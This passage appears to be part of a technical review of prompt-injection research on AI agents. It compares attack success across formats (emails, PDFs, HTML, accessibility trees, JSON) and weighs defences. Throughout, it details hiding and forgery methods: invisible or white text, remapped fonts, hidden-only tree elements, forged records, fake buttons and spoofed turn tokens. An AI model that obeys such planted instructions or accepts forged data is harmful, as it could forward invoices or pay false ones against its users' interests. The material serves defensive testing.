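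In the balanced design, every attack method appears equally often in both versions of every channel, so differences between methods can't create a gap between text and files. In the text version, success ranged from 0.2% for the least effective method to 16.6% for the most effective, which presented the attacker's request as the next step after a completed task. Only three of the 12 modified methods beat the unmodified request, which succeeded 5.5% of the time. If a tester had used the strongest method in emails and the unmodified request in PDFs, the difference between methods could have been mistaken for an effect of the format.

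### Changing what counts as success

The comparison between text and files in the same 14,560 runs also depends on the criterion for success.

| Criterion | Text | File |
|---|---|---|
| Agent attempts a sensitive action | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Full success, rule-based judge | 5.1% | 6.2% |
| Full success, model-based judge | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Full or partial success, model-based judge | 12.7% | 12.4% |

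Files look about 50% more dangerous than text when the measure is attempts at sensitive actions. With the model-based judge, the two formats have almost the same rate of full success, and text has a slightly higher success rate when partial successes are included.

The two judges disagree because they use different evidence. The rule-based judge checks whether the agent took a sensitive action with the right details or, for the three objectives that require only output, gave a short final answer consisting mainly of the target string. The model-based judge assesses whether the agent complied, based on the whole record of the run, the user's task and the attacker's objective.

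A rule can match an event even if the agent did not carry out the attacker's objective. This seems to have happened with obfuscated payloads, which the rule-based judge scored at 13.6% for both text and files, while the model-based judge scored them at 9.1% for text and 8.8% for files. The model-based judge can detect influence that no rule matches, such as a change of plan that never leads to a completed action. It found partial compliance in 1,060 runs, compared with 298 for the rule-based judge.

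The two judges' totals for full success are close, at 819 and 772 runs, but they may still disagree about individual runs. Ying and colleagues recommend keeping both verdicts and using the model-based judge to select runs for people to review. When comparing formats, I would also hide each run's format from the reviewers, as far as the record allows.

The attack objective makes a much larger difference than the choice of judge. According to the model-based judge, attacks fully succeeded in 35.7% of runs when the attacker wanted only certain output, and in 2.5% when the attacker wanted a sensitive action. The three output-only objectives made up about 9% of the runs but roughly 58% of the full successes.

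The mix of objectives can therefore create a large gap between formats. If half the objectives had been output-only, the same two rates would have given an average of 19.1% instead of 5.3%. A tester who used that mix for PDFs and the original mix for emails would measure a success rate more than three times as high for PDFs, even if the agent handled both formats identically. Printing an attacker's phrase is also much less harmful than sending money, which is another reason to report the two rates separately.

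All of these results come from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in one agent framework. Tencent Zhuque Lab tested a developer preview with no additional protections, and the channels could rank differently in a deployment that blocked risky tool calls. The tools for sensitive actions were simulations that recorded each call and returned an artificial result, so the test measures what the agent tried to do. A real email or payment service might have rejected some of those calls.

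The attacks were also static. *IterInject* used different test cases, but its results for the same model suggest that a persistent attacker could succeed far more often than 5.6% of the time. If success rates approached 100%, most differences between channels would shrink, although an attacker might find a weakness specific to one channel. Finally, neither judge scores whether the agent completed the user's task, so a low ASR in some channels could partly reflect the agent's trouble reading the content.

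### When and where the agent meets the payload

An agent may finish its task before it reaches the payload. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini on 20 scenarios, varying which of the first five tool calls returned the payload. Without a payload, the agent never took the attacker's action. The last two columns below separate whether the agent reached the payload from what happened afterwards.

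| Tool call with the payload | ASR | Runs that reached the payload, out of 20 | Successes among those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 18 | 12 (67%) |
| Second | 20% | 7 | 4 (57%) |
| Third | 10% | 7 | 2 (29%) |
| Fourth | 0% | 4 | 0 |
| Fifth | 0% | 1 | 0 |

The attack success rate (ASR) fell by two-thirds between the first and second calls, mainly because 13 of the 20 runs ended before the second call. Among runs that reached the payload, the rate fell only from 67% (of 18 runs) to 57% (of seven), a difference that could be due to chance. The zeros for the fourth and fifth calls are weak evidence of resistance, since every scenario required only three tools.

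An email with an attached PDF could produce the same pattern, because the agent opens the email first and the PDF second, if at all. A tester who plants the payload in the email in one condition and in the PDF in the other might find success rates of 60% and 20%, and conclude that PDFs are safer. The tester could remove this difference in what the agent reads by giving it a task that requires both, or by starting each run just before it opens the file containing the payload.

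Rashidi's second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an attack success rate of 0% at every position. With the payload in the first tool result, it called no tools in nine of the 20 runs and so never saw the payload. In the other 11, it called at least one tool but did not follow the payload. All 20 runs count as failed attacks, but only those 11 are evidence of resistance.

Mou and colleagues also found that attacks worked better when the agent encountered them earlier. Their tasks were much longer, averaging 15.56 steps, and they kept only payload positions that an agent had reached during a normal run. Early exit is therefore less likely to explain their result, although an agent under attack may still take a different route.

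Where the payload sits in the model's input also matters. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five models produce industrial documents, such as safety summaries and inspection reports, from source material. The researchers either hid the payload at a random point in the source document or added it to the end of the prompt. Over 3,000 attacks, ASR was 57.0% in the document and 73.2% in the prompt. Placing the payload in the prompt was more effective for all five payload types.

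Watson and colleagues suggest that the model may give more weight to text close to the point where it starts writing. But moving the payload into the prompt also moved it from the supplier's material to the user's request, which the model has more reason to obey. Their scoring adds some uncertainty because a program searched the output for marker text, and a text search cannot distinguish obedience from a warning that repeats the marker. In one case, a Claude Sonnet model repeated a confidential reference while warning that it looked out of place.

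Mou and colleagues tested position more directly by moving the payload between fields of the same tool response. It succeeded more often in later fields, which suggests that position matters even when the source stays the same. If an application inserts email text after the user's question but PDF text before it, injection could therefore succeed at different rates in the two formats, and the difference could disappear when both go in the same place.

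## Checking what the model receives from each file or page

Before comparing how a model responds to a payload in two formats, a tester needs to know whether the payload reached the model in both. Opening the files doesn't show this, because an invoice can look the same to a person in every format while the software passes the model extra sentences, fewer sentences or different words.

### How a page can differ from the model's input

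Browsers, PDF viewers and mail programs display only part of what a file contains. A PDF page, for instance, is largely a list of drawing commands, some of which place text at given coordinates. A command can place text beyond the edge of the page, draw it in white, or draw it in a mode that leaves no mark. Scanning software commonly uses this last mode to lay invisible text over the picture of a page so that people can search it. Text extractors read the commands, and many don't check whether the text is visible.

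Fonts can cause a mismatch that is harder to notice. A file stores a code for each character, and the font supplies the shape to draw. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) cites earlier work on fonts that change which shape goes with which code, so that the page displays one text and extraction returns another. A person sees an ordinary sentence, without any blank space or faint print.

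Accessibility labels are another source of text that most people never see. Developers write them for screen readers, for example to describe a button that has only an icon. They appear in the accessibility tree but not on the screen.

The table shows which inputs normally contain each kind of text. Converters differ, so the table can help narrow down where to look but is no substitute for checking the text the model receives.

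| Where the text is | What a person sees | Inputs that contain it | Inputs that omit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response header | Nothing | Raw response | All others |
| HTML comment | Nothing | HTML, raw response | Plain text, accessibility tree, screenshot |
| White or tiny text on a web page | Nothing | Plain text, HTML, raw response, usually the accessibility tree | Screenshot |
| Element that the page's styling switches off | Nothing | Plain text, HTML, raw response | Accessibility tree, screenshot |
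| Accessibility label | Nothing | HTML, raw response, accessibility tree | Plain text, screenshot |
| White or off-page text in a PDF | Nothing | Extracted text, usually | Page image |
| Text in a remapped font | Different words | Extracted text | Page image, which has the displayed words |

Khodayari and colleagues measured how often injections appear in these hiding places on the real web. They searched 1.2 billion URLs and two indexes of internet-connected servers, and confirmed 15,387 injections. Response headers contained 7,887, so a converter that discards headers would remove about half of the injections. Another 4,608 were in ordinary page elements, and 1,996 were in structured data, mostly the machine-readable descriptions that sites publish for search engines. The rest were in comments and metadata.

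When the researchers reloaded the pages in January 2026, they still found 2,939 of the injections in page elements, and they classified 92% of those as hidden. The most common way of hiding them was low contrast between the text and its background. But the researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast ratio was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text. Many people can read text somewhat below that threshold, and a model may be able to read it in a screenshot.

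### Comparing the input with the rendered page

A tester can check each format as follows:

1. Save the exact request that goes to the model, after all conversion, shortening and resizing. The text extractor's output is not enough, because later software may cut it.
2. Save a picture of the page as a person would see it, at the same time.
3. Search the saved request for the payload and record whether it is intact, altered, incomplete or missing. Check the character codes as well, since many log viewers don't display invisible characters. For images, check that the words are legible at the saved resolution.
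4. Record any sign in the request that the payload was hidden, such as its styling or the marks around a comment.
5. Repeat the first two steps with a clean copy of the file, to find any other differences between the formats.

If the note on the supplier's invoice is in white text, the saved HTML might contain both the note and the styling that makes it white. The plain text would contain the note but not its colour, and the screenshot would not show the note at all. An ASR of zero for the screenshot would therefore not be evidence of how the model treats instructions in images.

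The saved request has to come from the agent's own visit to the page. When Khodayari and colleagues reloaded pages to look for injections in page elements, a third of the injections were gone. Some sites had probably changed their content, but others may have served something different to an automated browser. Khodayari and colleagues also point out that a site could send a payload only to AI agents, and a tester who opened the page in a normal browser would never see it.

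Some providers convert PDFs on their own servers, so the tester can't save the final input. The tester can instead put a harmless sentence where the payload would go and ask the model to copy out everything it can read. If the sentence appears in the copy, the model received it, but its absence is less conclusive because the model may have received it and left it out.

### One hundred real injections in four representations

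In April 2026, Khodayari and colleagues also published a controlled comparison of web representations. They drew 100 distinct injections at random from their collection, each with a page on which it appeared. They gave every page to each of 13 models in four formats (plain text, HTML, raw response and browser snapshot), for 5,200 runs. The task was always to summarise the page. The researchers read each output to see whether the model had followed the injection and whether it had pointed it out.

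The table gives their success and failure rates. The counts and the last column follow from those rates and the published totals.

| Representation | Successes, out of 1,300 | ASR | Failed runs | ASR among completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 51 | 3.9% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| HTML | 14 | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Snapshot | 14 | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Raw response | 2 | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.2% |

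Khodayari and colleagues attribute the higher rate for plain text to flattening, which removes the signs that text was hidden on the page. Many of the injections came from hidden parts of a page. HTML keeps the comment marks and styling that show this, and a snapshot keeps some information about what is visible.

They also warn that the low rates for HTML and raw responses partly reflect failed runs, because these representations are much longer than the others and some pages exceeded a model's input limit.

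Failed runs can't easily explain the whole gap, though. Leaving them out raises the ASR for HTML from 1.1% to only about 1.4%. To match the 51 successes in plain text, the injection would have had to succeed in 37 (14%) of the 264 failed HTML runs. Even the most vulnerable group of models had a lower rate than that in plain text, where it followed 8.0% of the injections.

### Why model size changes the calculation

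The 1.4% and the 4.0% are averages over different mixes of models. Small models failed most often and also followed injections most often. Leaving out failed runs therefore removes a disproportionate number of small-model runs, mainly from HTML and raw responses. The remaining HTML runs come from a more resistant mix of models, which would make HTML look safer than plain text even if representation had no effect.

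Khodayari and colleagues report failures by representation and by model size, but their text does not report them for each combination of the two. Their totals still allow a partial breakdown. The success counts below are reconstructed from rounded percentages.

| Models | Successes in plain text | Successes in the other three | Failed runs, all representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (3 models) | 24 of 300 (8.0%) | 26 of 900 (2.9%) | 16.2% |
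| Medium (5) | 12 of 500 (2.4%) | 0 of 1,500 | 14.2% |
| Large (3) | 10 of 300 (3.3%) | 4 of 900 (0.4%) | 12.0% |
| Closed-source (2) | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | 0 of 600 | 3.9% |

Every successful injection against medium and closed-source models came from plain text. The two closed-source models completed about 96% of their runs, so incomplete runs are very unlikely to explain their results, though there were only five successes.

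Failed runs matter much more for the small models, which had 10 to 14 successful attacks in HTML and 195 failed runs across all four representations. A raw response contains the HTML and more, so a page that is too long as HTML is also too long as a raw response. At most about half of the 195 failures could therefore have been on HTML. Depending on how many were, the small models' ASR on completed HTML runs was between about 3.3% and 6.9%, compared with roughly 8% for plain text. With so few successes, 6.9% would be hard to distinguish from the plain-text rate.

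The complete per-run data would allow a better comparison. A tester could compare the ASR using only the pages that each model summarised in both representations, so that each average covers the same models and injections.

### Testing the flattening account

Even comparing completed runs would not show which injections reached the model. Some of the 100 were probably missing from the plain text because they were in headers, comments or metadata. If half were missing, the ASR among those that arrived would be about 8% rather than 4%. Correcting for this would widen the gap between plain text and HTML, since HTML keeps more of those parts.

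Snapshots could be affected even more. Browsers leave an element out of the accessibility tree if the page's styling switches it off, so the snapshot's 1.1% may partly reflect missing payloads. We can't tell from the models' outputs how often this happened. The models followed an injection in 81 runs and pointed one out in 838, and they did both in six of these runs. Another 654 runs failed. In the remaining 70% or so, the model summarised the page without following or mentioning the injection, which might mean that it ignored the injection or never received it.

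Length is another possible explanation, because HTML surrounds the injection with far more text, which might make it less prominent. The snapshots are some evidence against this, since they rarely exceeded a model's limit and still had a low ASR, but only if they contained the injections.

If the flattening account is right, plain text should have a higher ASR than HTML when the page hid the injection, and about the same ASR when the injection was visible. The comparison should include only injections that arrive intact in both representations. If the gap is equally large for visible injections, the lost signs of hiding can't be the cause. A tester could check the effect of length by adding harmless text to the plain version until it is as long as the HTML.

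The low percentages also depend on the injections. Almost all of them bluntly told the model to drop its task, and many in the wider collection asked only for nonsense such as random numbers. The models had no tools, so the results don't show how often an injection would get an agent to forward an invoice or make a payment.

### Hidden text in PDFs

*CrackedPDFs*, released in July 2026, applies a similar check to PDFs on a large scale. Thienpreecha and Subramanian generated one-page invoices, memos, forms and other documents, and hid instructions in some of them. The dataset has 9,774 files with hidden instructions and 19,548 harmless ones. The hiding methods varied in three ways:

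- where the text was placed: off the page, near the margin or inside the page;
- how it was drawn: in an invisible mode, in a tiny font, in white or in low contrast;
- whether it was in a new set of drawing commands or an existing one.

Some files used more elaborate methods, such as splitting the instruction into fragments or spelling it out as an acrostic.

To check each file, the researchers read its drawing commands directly and ran two common Python text extractors, pdfplumber and either pypdf or its predecessor PyPDF2. They also rendered the page as an image and used text recognition to check that the instruction wasn't visible. A file entered the dataset only if the instruction appeared in the direct reading and the file passed the other checks.

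Because of this selection, the dataset can't show how often hidden text survives extraction in general. Thienpreecha and Subramanian do not report survival separately for each hiding method and extractor. They also tested detectors rather than agents, so they report no ASR. The dataset is public and records how each instruction was hidden, so a developer could run the files through an agent's own PDF software and calculate the survival rate for each method.

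The detector results bear on flattening. PromptGuard, a text classifier from Meta, received only the extracted text and caught 25.2% of the 973 test files that contained instructions. A detector that combined the text with information from the PDF, such as where and how the file drew its text, caught 971 of them. Unlike PromptGuard, the combined detector had been trained on other files from the same generator, so the gap overstates the value of the PDF's structure. Two models that used structure alone had F1 scores of 0.502 and 0.651, compared with 0.960 for the combined detector. F1 accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

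The combined detector also wrongly flagged 78 harmless files. Its reported accuracies imply that at least 77 of these were among the 973 matched controls, which are harmless variants of the documents that carried instructions. The detector therefore flagged about 8% of the controls.

The combined detector was less reliable on hiding methods that were not in its training data. With acrostics, it scored the file containing the instruction higher than its harmless counterpart only 42.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Acrostics also make it harder to check whether the instruction survived extraction, because the extractor may preserve every letter but change the order of the lines, which would destroy the message.

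Tagging payloads to make them easier to find can distort a test's results. One detector that used only word statistics got a perfect score, but it relied partly on marker words that the researchers had inserted to validate the files. In a test of agents, a conspicuous marker could similarly affect the result by making the payload look suspicious or more official. Searching the saved input for the payload's own words avoids this problem.

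### Text that only the accessibility tree contains

On Android phones, agents often work mainly from the accessibility tree. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi et al., 2026) tested two such agent frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, with two open-weight models. In one of its nine attacks, an app displayed harmless text and put an instruction in an element that appeared only in the tree. The user asked for a summary of the visible content, but the attacker wanted the agent to open the phone's settings, find the software build number and report it.

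| Framework and input | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 35B |
|---|---|---|
| MobileRun, tree only | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| MobileRun, tree and screenshot | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mobile-Use, tree and screenshot | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In MobileRun, adding a screenshot rarely stopped agents from following the injected instruction, even though they could have noticed that the instruction was missing from the screen. A developer who wants to use the screenshot as a safeguard may need software that compares it with the tree before the model receives either.

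The ASR also understates how often the hidden text influenced the agent. In Mobile-Use, Qwen began the attacker's task in four of five runs and completed it in two. With so few runs, the measured differences between models and frameworks on this attack are only rough estimates.

MobileRun was also vulnerable to payloads in web pages, calendar entries, notes and contacts, with success rates of 70% to 95% for Gemma and 60% to 90% for Qwen. The hidden instruction's success rates were within those ranges, at 95% for Gemma and 65% for Qwen. Hiding the instruction could still have an effect, because each attack used a different app and user task. Testing for that effect would require putting the same instruction in the same app, once on the screen and once only in the tree.

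These rates are far above the 1.1% that Khodayari and colleagues found for browser snapshots, which are also a kind of accessibility tree. The Android study tested payloads written for agents that could act on them, and it gave those agents control of a phone. Khodayari and colleagues used crude injections from real sites and asked only for summaries. The 1.1% is therefore poor evidence that accessibility trees protect agents in general.

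### Invisible text in email

Many emails have an HTML body, which can contain text hidden from the recipient in the same ways as on a web page. The security company Forcepoint demonstrated this with a summariser that it had deliberately left unprotected. Outlook did not display the hidden instruction, but the model received it because the summariser's software combined the email's headers and HTML body into one prompt.

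Attackers have since tried the technique in real invoice fraud. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, summarises a campaign that Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists the company's own report on the campaign, dated 26 October. The emails impersonated a cybersecurity firm, contained invoices for about $88,000 and usually went to financial controllers. The visible text appeared to come from the recipient's chief executive or a co-founder and offered a discount that was about to expire. In hidden text, the attackers told any agent reading the message to forward it, with its PDF, to an address that looked like part of the accounts-payable process at the recipient's company.

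To hide this text, the attackers put it in a tiny white element that took up no space and wrote it in invisible Unicode characters, the method that succeeded only in the file version of the DeepSeek Harness test. They also marked the element so that screen readers would skip it, which normally removes it from the accessibility tree. An agent that received the HTML could get the instruction, but one that worked from the tree or a screenshot probably would not. Software that deletes invisible characters would remove the instruction from the HTML too.

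This shows that attackers sent instructions meant for agents, but not that any agent obeyed them. Trent reports that Sublime Security tried the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some recognised the attack and advised reporting it. The last two responses show that the text reached the model. If a model didn't mention the text, it may have been lost in conversion or the model may have ignored it. Trent reports no case in which an agent forwarded the email. Proving an effect would require a log of the agent forwarding it, and ideally a second run on the same email without the hidden text to confirm the cause.

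Much of the hidden text in emails is aimed at security tools rather than email agents. In June 2026, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) reported that almost all the injections Sublime Security was seeing in real emails tried to make security tools classify a malicious message as harmless. The company calls these attacks "indirect" and attacks on email agents "direct", so its counts of indirect injection don't match the usual meaning of the term. Some hidden text contains no instructions. In one phishing email, attackers had copied in part of a legitimate newsletter to make the message look normal to a filter. Sublime Security thinks this could work if the email has few other suspicious features, but its own system caught that message.

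Invisible characters don't necessarily indicate an attack on a model either. Microsoft (2026) found a large phishing campaign that used the same kind of characters to split up words such as "funding" so that email filters would not recognise them. The campaign began in February and lasted about three months. A scanner that counted every message with invisible characters as prompt injection would have included the whole campaign. To identify an attempted attack on an agent, an investigator has to decode the hidden text and check whether it contains an instruction or false information meant for a model.

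## Testing whether data structure protects the agent or exposes it

Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed injections less often when web pages were represented as HTML than as plain text, which suggests that structure protects a model. But structure may also expose a model, because the data injection attacks of Choi and colleagues work by imitating it. Testing for both effects requires separate success rates for injected instructions and data injection.

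### How a model works out who wrote what

JSON has no built-in way to mark a value as trusted, so a model reading a supplier's invoice has to infer from the field names which values the supplier could have written. It also has to use the delimiters to identify where a note in the invoice ends.

A parser never treats an escaped quotation mark, one with a backslash before it, as the end of the note. If the supplier types an imitation of a second invoice in the note, the parser reads all of it as part of the note. A language model instead relies on what it has learned about how records usually look, so it may take the imitation for a real record despite the backslashes. Choi and colleagues call this probabilistic delimiter injection. Unlike an SQL injection, which needs exactly the right character, it can work with one that is only similar.

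Models make the same kind of mistake about who is speaking in a conversation. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained a simple classifier on models' internal activations. The training passages were identical except for their role tags, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then gave four models text that was written like a user's message but tagged as a tool's output. The classifier rated this text 76–88% likely to be the user's, and at most 20% likely to be a tool's. In another test, they kept a web page's command to upload a secret file the same and varied the text that introduced it. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when the classifier rated the command least likely to be user text, and 70% of the time when it rated the command most likely to be.

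Exact delimiters still affect some models. Chat models mark the start and end of each turn with reserved tokens. An attacker can type the same characters into a web page or email, and the developer's software determines whether they reach the model as a reserved token or as several ordinary ones. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared these two encodings of the same text. Using ordinary tokens lowered the attack success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points in three of four model families. For one type of attack on Llama 3.1, it fell from 97.8% to 39.7%.

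On the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, the difference was 8 points for one type of attack and almost nothing for the other. The 8-point gap grew to 50 when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning, which suggests that it had been using reasoning to identify the forged turn from its text. Even on Llama 3.1, an attacker who searched for alternative spellings raised the ASR from 39.7% to about 92% without using any reserved tokens. Models therefore identify boundaries partly from special tokens and partly from ordinary text that resembles them.

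This also limits what escaping can do. In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, Rashidi (2026) tested a common tool for inserting outside text into prompts. By default, the tool replaces angle brackets and a few other characters with codes, a protection designed for web pages. With GPT-4o mini, this escaping lowered the ASR from 56% to 12% for one set of forged markers with angle brackets. Forged speaker labels made of only a name and a colon worked every time, with or without escaping, because the tool doesn't alter colons.

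### Two boundaries in the same record

Instruction injection crosses the boundary between instructions and data, while data injection crosses the one between trusted and untrusted data.

Suppose the invoice record has an approval field that only the accounting system can fill in, and the user asks the agent to pay all approved invoices. An attacker using instruction injection would write a note telling the agent to forward the invoice to someone else. In a data injection, the attacker would make the note look like the end of one record and the start of another whose approval field is filled in. The agent would then pay the false invoice while doing what the user asked, so a defence that checks whether the agent has left its task would miss the attack.

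An attacker can forge a single field of structured data, a whole object such as an email, or the record of an entire tool call. In tests by Choi and colleagues, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ran an attacker's command because a comment on a software project appeared to come from one of its maintainers. All three also approved malicious code after reading a forged tool response that showed a harmless change.

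Attackers could exploit the reference numbers that web agents use to click page elements. A shopper's review could contain a line that looked like a "Read More" button but had the number of the real "Buy Now" button. The agent would choose the fake button to read more reviews, and its software would look up the number and click "Buy Now". The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser, but failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gives each element a random code that the attacker can't predict.

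### Six models on JSON and web elements

In their July 2026 study, Choi and colleagues also tested six models outside any agent. Each model received a tool response and a question, such as who sent an email or which reference number belonged to the Submit button. An attack succeeded if the model answered with the attacker's value. The JSON responses covered emails, calendar events, files, software issues and comments, and paper reviews. The web responses listed page elements in the format Nanobrowser uses.

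The counts in the table are reconstructed from the percentages.

| Model | JSON | Web elements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% (28 of 67) | 100.0% (15 of 15) |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% (27) | 100.0% (15) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% (29) | 93.3% (14) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% (25) | 60.0% (9) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% (23) | 33.3% (5) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% (21) | 33.3% (5) |

Choi and colleagues list 112 JSON cases and 45 web cases. Their benign utility figures fit those totals, but their attack success rates fit smaller ones. All six web rates are multiples of 1/15, and the JSON rates match whole numbers out of 67. The researchers may have run only 15 attacks on web elements, or repeated 15 attacks with the same results. Either way, the web figures are based on about 15 distinct cases.

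The near-identical rates for Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are weak evidence that format made no difference to them. Five successes in only 15 cases give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 58%, so either model's true web rate could be well above or below its JSON rate. The gap for GPT-5.2 is much harder to attribute to chance, because its intervals are about 80% to 100% for web elements and 31% to 54% for JSON.

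### What the gap measures

The main attacks copied the web format's delimiters exactly but JSON's only imperfectly. The software that produced the JSON escaped quotation marks, so the attacker's forged record contained backslashes that a real record would not. Real web agents do not escape the brackets in their element lists, so Choi and colleagues used real delimiters for the false button in the web payloads.

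They also tried other delimiters on GPT-5.2, including curly quotation marks and dollar signs in JSON, and the wrong kinds of bracket in web elements.

| Delimiters in the payload | JSON | Web elements |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Not tested | 100.0% |
| Inexact | 35.8–43.3% (five variants) | 20.0–53.3% (four variants) |

Most of the gap disappears when both formats use inexact delimiters, with the ASR averaging about 40% across the JSON variants and 37% across the web element variants. Within the web test, replacing the real delimiters lowered the ASR by 47 to 80 points. Most of the gap for GPT-5.2 therefore seems to come from the software leaving delimiters unescaped, rather than from a property of web pages.

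If that is right, escaping brackets in page text would lower GPT-5.2's web rate to about its JSON rate. The web rate would still be well above zero, since attacks with escaped quotation marks succeeded 41.8% of the time. A tester could also run the JSON attacks without escaping. If real delimiters are the cause, the JSON rate should rise towards 100%.

The web and JSON tests also differ in other ways. The example web question calls for a reference number, while some JSON questions call for a count or a summary. The web data was synthetic, and most of the JSON came from real services. Without an attack, the models answered 97.8% to 100% of the web questions correctly, but only 81.2% to 84.8% of the JSON questions. Some JSON attacks may have failed because the model misread the record, so the JSON attack success rates could understate how often models accept forged data when they read the record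 correctly.

### Instruction injection and data injection on one agent

Choi and colleagues then compared the two kinds of attack on an agent running GPT-5.2. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, banking, travel and chat tools, and had the tools return JSON. AgentDojo's existing instruction injections succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attempts, compared with 49.1% of 108 attempts for the new data injections.

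The two sets of attacks had different payloads and objectives, and the AgentDojo instructions were well known by the time OpenAI trained GPT-5.2. So the very low rate doesn't show that the agent would resist all instructions. In the wrapper test by Mou and colleagues, GPT-5 was most resistant to a wrapper that earlier benchmarks, including AgentDojo, had already used.

*Beyond Instruction Override*, an Amazon paper by Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), makes a more closely matched comparison. The researchers wrote several attacks for each of 90 cases, keeping the user's task, the attacker, the payload's location and the harmful outcome the same within each case. In one case, the user tells an agent to settle a refund using the amount in the platform's order record. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence supports a refund of $1,074.99. Some versions of the evidence contain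 a request for the higher amount, while others state that it is the authorised total or misquote the refund policy.

Averaged over five models, direct requests succeeded 15.0% of the time, false statements about the current state of affairs 18.6%, and false rules 21.2%. These differences are far smaller than the 49-point gap on AgentDojo. However, Zhang and colleagues' requests were relevant to the user's task, and their false statements did not have to imitate a trusted record. The larger gap on AgentDojo may therefore come from forged structure, the familiarity of the instructions, or how far those instructions departed from the task.

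The gap between the ASRs of instruction injection and data injection widens when a defence looks for instructions. A defence that detects and removes suspicious passages lowered the ASR of direct requests from 15.0% to 2.4%, but lowered the ASR of false statements about the current state only from 18.6% to 12.1%. In Choi and colleagues' test, the detector Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the 108 data injections. A low ASR for instruction injection behind such a filter is therefore poor evidence of how well the same format resists forged data.

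### What the defences cost

Three defences address the data structure. The first adds a random suffix to each field name, so an attacker can't write a convincing field in advance. The second, stripping, removes quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from any field an outsider can write. The third, provenance tracking, labels each value with its source and blocks actions that depend on untrusted values. Choi and colleagues ran random suffixes and provenance tracking on the AgentDojo agent, along with Progent, a system that checks tool calls against a policy.

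| Defence | Data injection ASR | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Tool policies (Progent) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Provenance tracking (CaMeL, strict) | 0% | 36.5% |

Random names lowered benign utility by only about three points, but 31 attacks still succeeded. These attacks typically added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. For example, if the user asks for the total of all transactions, the agent may include a false one even though its field names lack the suffix.

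Ordinary code might avoid this mistake, because a parser would count only the real transactions. In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) found that all 15 models they tested filtered and combined JSON data more accurately by writing code than by answering directly. They did not test attacks, and the forged text could still mislead a model that reads the response before writing the code.

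Choi and colleagues tested stripping only on the six models outside an agent. Stripping lowered the ASR to 0–3.0% on JSON and 0–26.7% on web elements. But it removed characters from legitimate web addresses and file paths, so benign utility fell to 67.9–72.3% on JSON and 67.2–80.6% on web elements. Stripping fewer characters would preserve more of this content, but an attacker could then use the remaining characters to imitate a delimiter.

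CaMeL's strict version stopped every data injection, but the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence. The agent lost even more utility in Zhang and colleagues' test, where CaMeL lowered the average ASR from 17.0% to 1.3% and benign utility from 95.3% to 13.3%. Zhang and colleagues wrote their own policies for CaMeL, so another set of policies might block fewer legitimate tasks. The ASR may also be low partly because the agent rarely reached the action that the attacker wanted to change.

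CaMeL separates the model that reads untrusted data from the model that chooses actions, but without provenance tracking, data injection still succeeded 25.0% of the time because the forged delimiters led the reading model to extract the wrong values. The normal version, with provenance tracking, did little better at 23.1%. Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug that dropped the provenance labels when the reading model extracted a value.

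### Why a correct guess matters for web elements but not JSON

In the test outside an agent, Choi and colleagues also checked what happens if an attacker knows the random text. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the six models.

| What the attacker uses | JSON | Web elements |
|---|---|---|
| The original name or number | 0.0–3.0% | 0.0% |
| A wrong guess | 0.0–1.5% | 0.0% |
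| The correct random text | 0.0–3.0% | 60.0–100.0% |

For web elements, the random code replaces the reference number, so the attacker needs the code. A false button leads to "Buy Now" only if its code is correct, and even then it has real delimiters around it. The defence depends entirely on keeping the code secret.

In JSON, the suffix only makes a false field look more authentic. The attack almost always failed even with the correct suffix, so keeping the suffix secret can't be the main reason for the low ASR. A likely reason is that Choi and colleagues also gave the models a prompt telling them to trust only fields with the suffix. They mention no such prompt for web elements. The prompt may have made the models track field boundaries more carefully, and the backslashes in the forged record would have helped them detect the forgery.

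A tester could check this by using the prompt and the suffixes separately, then adding a similar prompt to the web test. If the warning is the cause, the ASR should stay low whenever the prompt is present, even if the attacker has the correct text.

A correct code also made some web attacks more successful than they were without the defence. Successes out of 15 rose from 5 to 11 for Opus 4.5, from 9 to 14 for Sonnet 4.5, and from 5 to 9 for Gemini 3 Pro. Perhaps a random code makes a false button look more authentic than a simple number does. These counts are small, but they are another reason not to treat 33.3% as the settled success rate for web attacks on Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

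An attacker is very unlikely to guess a code by chance. If each of the six characters is a lowercase letter or a digit, there are 36^6 possible codes, or about 2.2 billion. The defence is more likely to fail because a code leaks, for instance if the agent reuses it and shows it in a reply that the attacker can read.

### When structure helps and when it can be forged

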